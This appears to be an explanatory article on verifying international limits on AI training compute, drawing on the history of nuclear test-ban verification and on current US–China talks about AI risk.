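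Post-training can now add much more ability per FLOP. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI has not published the figure. If a law counted all training FLOP together, this additional training would barely raise the total. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty addresses this problem with a separate limit on post-training, but someone would have to decide how many FLOP of post-training are dangerous.

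Developers also use compute that the laws may leave out. Generating artificial text to train Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget. The AI Act counts this compute, but the revoked US executive order did not. Neither includes the training of the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Giving a finished model tools such as web search can also improve its results without further training.

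A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers (inference), for example by reasoning at greater length. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that rapid growth in inference compute would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none places any duty on inference. It suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough compute on each answer.

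Test data show that models can make up for less training compute by using more tokens per answer, but only to a limited extent. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' scores on similar science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,000. He puts the difference at a factor of about 25, but his token counts give about 14. At either rate, making up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute would multiply the work per answer by thousands.

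That may be impossible, because he found that scores stop improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every level of inference. He wrote the analysis as a MIRI fellow with Barnett as his mentor, so it is not independent support for MIRI's proposal.

He is more concerned about developers who have a model reason at length to produce good answers and then train the next model on those answers. Repeating this could raise ability without larger training runs. He cannot tell from his data whether developers do this successfully, but he found that the cost is falling, with the price of reaching a given score on one collection of tests dropping about 73-fold a year.

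### A warning sign or a treaty limit?

Epoch AI still sees advantages in counting training compute, because developers decide roughly how much to use before they begin, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. The most capable models will probably continue to be those trained with the most compute. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to choose which models to examine, and *Beyond Training* calls it a useful "pre-screen." If they flag a harmless model, they can test and clear it, and they can revise the threshold as methods improve.

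A treaty that bans all training above a fixed amount of compute has less room for error. Suppose governments decide that models trained with 10^26 FLOP and today's methods are too dangerous, and want a limit that will last five years. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, they must set the limit at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, the limit must be about 10^22 FLOP. If it falls tenfold, the limit must be 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in a month.

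Lowering the limit after someone has trained a dangerous model would be too late. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Other governments could not verify that the model's owner had deleted every copy. He accepts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if efficiency kept improving, and concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research. Fairly few people can advance the leading models, which would help with enforcement, but AI systems that can do the research would make such restrictions far less effective.

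A pause can also become less stable because the parties keep acquiring chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower starts cheating after both have paused for two years, with their compute doubling every six months, it needs less than six months, so the leader has much less time to discover the breach and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries for just under 19 months. Halving those costs extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling them makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

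These dates depend on invented payoffs and on a scenario of very rapid AI progress, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more general and suggests that a long pause would need limits on both training runs and the growth of the chip stock.

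## How much certainty should a treaty partner demand?

Whether a treaty is verifiable depends on more than the detection threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1988 that it also depends on how much good the treaty does, how likely the other side is to cheat, and how much risk a government will accept. People can therefore agree about what the instruments can detect and still disagree about whether the treaty is verifiable.

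### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. According to Daley's essay *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Americans asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three.

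The two sides had once been further apart. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union suggested three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean recalled that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had again mentioned two or three inspections in October 1962. The American figure had fallen to seven by February 1963.

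Seismology alone could not produce any of these numbers. Suppose 50 events a year remained ambiguous and inspectors randomly chose which to visit. The table shows their chance of visiting at least one real test.

| Inspections a year | If one event was a test | If five events were tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Real inspectors would do better because they would go to the most suspicious sites first. But a government that wanted to catch every test would have found seven inspections almost as unsatisfactory as three, while one that only wanted to deter a series of tests might have accepted either number. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued at the time that by asking for only seven,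 Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few inspections.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records their reply that they would still prefer a complete ban, but could accept one limited to three environments without inspection. The resulting treaty left underground testing lawful, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued it for more than 25 years. The two sides had disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number of inspections.

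### Any violation, or one that matters

Governments can judge verification by two standards. The strict standard requires near-certain detection of any violation, however small. The timely-warning standard requires a good chance of detecting violations large enough to matter, early enough for the other parties to respond.

The case for the more lenient standard rests on deterrence. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a treaty to a rule that keeps each party on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop someone from crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. The same idea fits in a simple formula. Let p be the chance of being caught, L the loss a cheater suffers if caught, and G the gain if not. A calculating government will comply if

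p × L > (1 − p) × G

A monitor who catches half of all violations deters cheating if the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from going undetected. If the monitor catches only a tenth, the loss must be more than nine times the gain. The monitor has to guess how the other government values that loss and gain, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a government that knows little about its rival will tend to demand more verification than deterrence requires.

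Standards also shift with politics. In 1974 the United States considered an uncertainty factor of 2 adequate for monitoring the 150 kt limit. That factor was based on a 90 percent range and equals about 2.5 on the 95 percent range that later became usual. By 1988 the accepted factor was 1.3, the same accuracy officials claimed for CORRTEX, the on-site method they favored. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that a government should base its standard on the protection it needs, not on the merits of a particular instrument.

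A secret nuclear test of 50 tons would fall below the IMS's detection threshold even in favorable rock in Asia, so a complete test ban fails the strict standard. Whether it meets the timely-warning standard depends on what the tester would learn. If tests between 100 tons and 1 kt are the ones that help a state improve its weapons, as the National Research Council judged, a missed 50-ton test does little harm. A decoupled 500-ton test is a harder case because it falls within that range and might also escape identification. In either case, the tester would still have to turn the results into weapons and deploy them, so even late detection would be of some use.

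Daley points out that a monitor who discovers an undeclared training run after the developer has finished and copied the model has information but no warning. Suppose such a run uses 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s over 100 days, and a monitor who checks once a week has a 20 percent chance of finding it each time. The chance of finding it before it ends is 96 percent. If governments then need 30 days to investigate and respond, only the first ten checks come early enough, and the chance of a useful warning falls to 89 percent. An evader with about 97,000 H100s could finish the same run in 30 days. The larger cluster would be easier to find, but even the first weekly check would come too late to leave governments 30 days to respond.

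The formula above assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the gain, but one who has copied the finished model may still keep it. In that case the condition for deterrence becomes p × L > G, and with a 90 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be ten times as large as before. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

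The timely-warning standard is also harder to define for AI, because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Daley's example agreement avoids part of this problem. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it, but neither would have to stop training. He expects this to appeal to governments that fear surprise more than they value secrecy. A leader who believed a short lead would become permanent would have little reason to join.

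### Six imperfect layers

A monitor can combine several sources, none of which is reliable by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND, proposes six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | A supplier could have tampered with the chips |
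| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare traffic with declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis problem |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors check whether declared work accounts for the site's activity | The analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
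| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between employees' accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and his colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and think that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Most of these systems do not exist yet, and the working paper had not gone through formal peer review. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 H100s would fall outside its scope.

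The chance that a violation escapes all six layers depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If each layer misses half of all violations and the misses are unrelated, only 1.6 percent of violations (0.5^6) escape all six. The next table keeps the same miss rate for each layer but lets some layers fail together.

| Which layers fail together | Chance that all six miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
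| The three technical layers | 6% |
| The three technical layers, and separately the three that rely on people | 25% |
| All six | 50% |

A single deception could plausibly defeat all three technical layers. If a state keeps chips out of the declared stock and runs them in a secret building, that building may have no approved chips, taps or sensors to record the work. Secrecy can also weaken the other three layers together, because a small, isolated team has fewer people who might report the project, contradict each other or talk to a foreign agent. Nuclear monitors face a milder version of this problem. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that different methods of estimating yield have partly correlated errors, so a second method helps less than it would if the errors were unrelated.

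More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers raises a false alarm against an honest state 5 percent of the time, at least one does so 26 percent of the time. If a monitor waits for two alarms before accusing a state, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 3 percent, but the chance of missing a violation rises from 1.6 to 11 percent.

Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so governments could set them up soon. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting an illegal run, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With 30 employees, it would be 26 percent. A government running the project could choose loyal staff and threaten them, making every employee less likely to report. Baker and his colleagues therefore discuss ways to protect whistleblowers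 from their own governments.

Intelligence agencies can direct inspectors to undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, uses voluntary tips from national agencies. Inspectors then visit the suspect site and can gather evidence that other governments may accept. The United States could not support its accusation about the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 this way, because the treaty that provides for inspections is not in force. Relying on tips also makes inspectors less independent, because they will probably miss the sites that the agencies miss.

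### Access and secrets

The Soviet complaint about spies in 1961 reflected a real problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when outside monitoring is insufficient and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

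Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare two kinds of weapons to show how much monitoring depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, so satellites can monitor them without exposing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks it may also see a company's valuable processes. Daley places AI data centers between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military.

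An inspector checking a compute limit might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. That information could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading company trains its models. Better analysis increases this exposure, because a rival can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The rival can also store the records and analyze them years later with better tools.

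Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give the monitor only the answer to the compliance question and let the monitored state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A chip might report only whether its total computation stayed below a limit. Even then, frequent reports could reveal the timing of a company's experiments, so daily reports would expose more than quarterly ones, though they would give earlier warning. Researchers have tested ways to reduce such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole treaty system could do so against a hostile government.

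Daley fears a feedback loop. A state worried about espionage restricts access, which leaves its partner less certain. Opponents of the treaty in the partner country then use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and makes the first state more worried about espionage. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley sees a precedent in how opponents of a test ban used uncertainty about decoupling.

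The argument is plausible, but the loop is not inevitable. Under Gorbachev, Moscow changed its mind about on-site yield measurements, and it did not need a technical breakthrough that removed the risk of spying to do so. A partner that adopts the timely-warning standard also needs less access than one that insists on certainty.

Joint experiments might narrow the technical part of the dispute before negotiations begin. Daley proposes tests of possible evasion methods, with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. Sensitive details would go to a panel that both sides trust. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. He thinks AI will require much shorter cycles.

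### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker's 2023 review covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and later US–Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them.

This record is good, but it covers few cases and would omit any violation that nobody discovered. Even if a system had detected three out of three attempts, its true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Baker also found no clear violations of the test bans, but the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that the United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of letting radioactive debris from underground tests cross borders, which the 1963 treaty forbids. The dispute over June 2020 came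 after Baker's review and shows how long an alleged violation can remain unresolved.

The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Baker concludes that governments should start with a limited system for AI and give it the legal authority to expand.

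He argues that the main difficulties of verifying AI rules could become comparable to those governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. Almost all states agreed to disclose their civilian nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed nuclear weapon bases, so revealing the locations of data centers should also be possible. He roughly estimates that direct inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. But these conclusions depend on secure, private and affordable ways of checking chips, which researchers still have to develop.

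The dual use of AI chips weakens the comparison with test bans more than the comparison with IAEA inspections. Few lawful activities resemble a nuclear explosion of several kilotons. But uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and inspectors have long measured stocks of it to check that none has gone missing. Compute accounting applies the same method to chip-hours. This is harder because uranium and plutonium are scarce and emit radiation, while a chip-hour leaves nothing to measure unless someone recorded it.

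The comparison fails more seriously once a model is complete. The early IAEA system missed secret facilities, but Baker reports that every weapons program behind them was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Inspectors could recover from these mistakes because building a bomb took years. A large training run may take only months, and its owner can copy the finished model to other computers almost immediately.

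A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective over time. A 150 kt explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1974, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. A monitoring system that is adequate when the parties sign a treaty would therefore have to detect ever smaller training runs to provide the same protection. Baker acknowledged that governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold.

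Daley adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could escape the other's weapons, but that leaders who believe the winner of an AI race will dominate permanently may have no comparable reason for restraint, however good the verification is.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but not to verify limits. In 2024 an American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland, where the Chinese side dismissed concerns about uncontrolled AI as academic and turned to US export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, as saying that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap." Later in 2024, the two governments still agreed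 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue they announced in September. The governments planned to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither description mentions verification or a limit on training compute.

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would not give either government access to the other's data centers. The official Chinese account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and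 keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work. Outsiders would find compliance very hard to check, because a satellite cannot show whether a person approved an order.

The incident channel could become a modest first step toward the limited system that Baker recommends. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. Because each government would write its own reports, it could withhold an embarrassing one. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.
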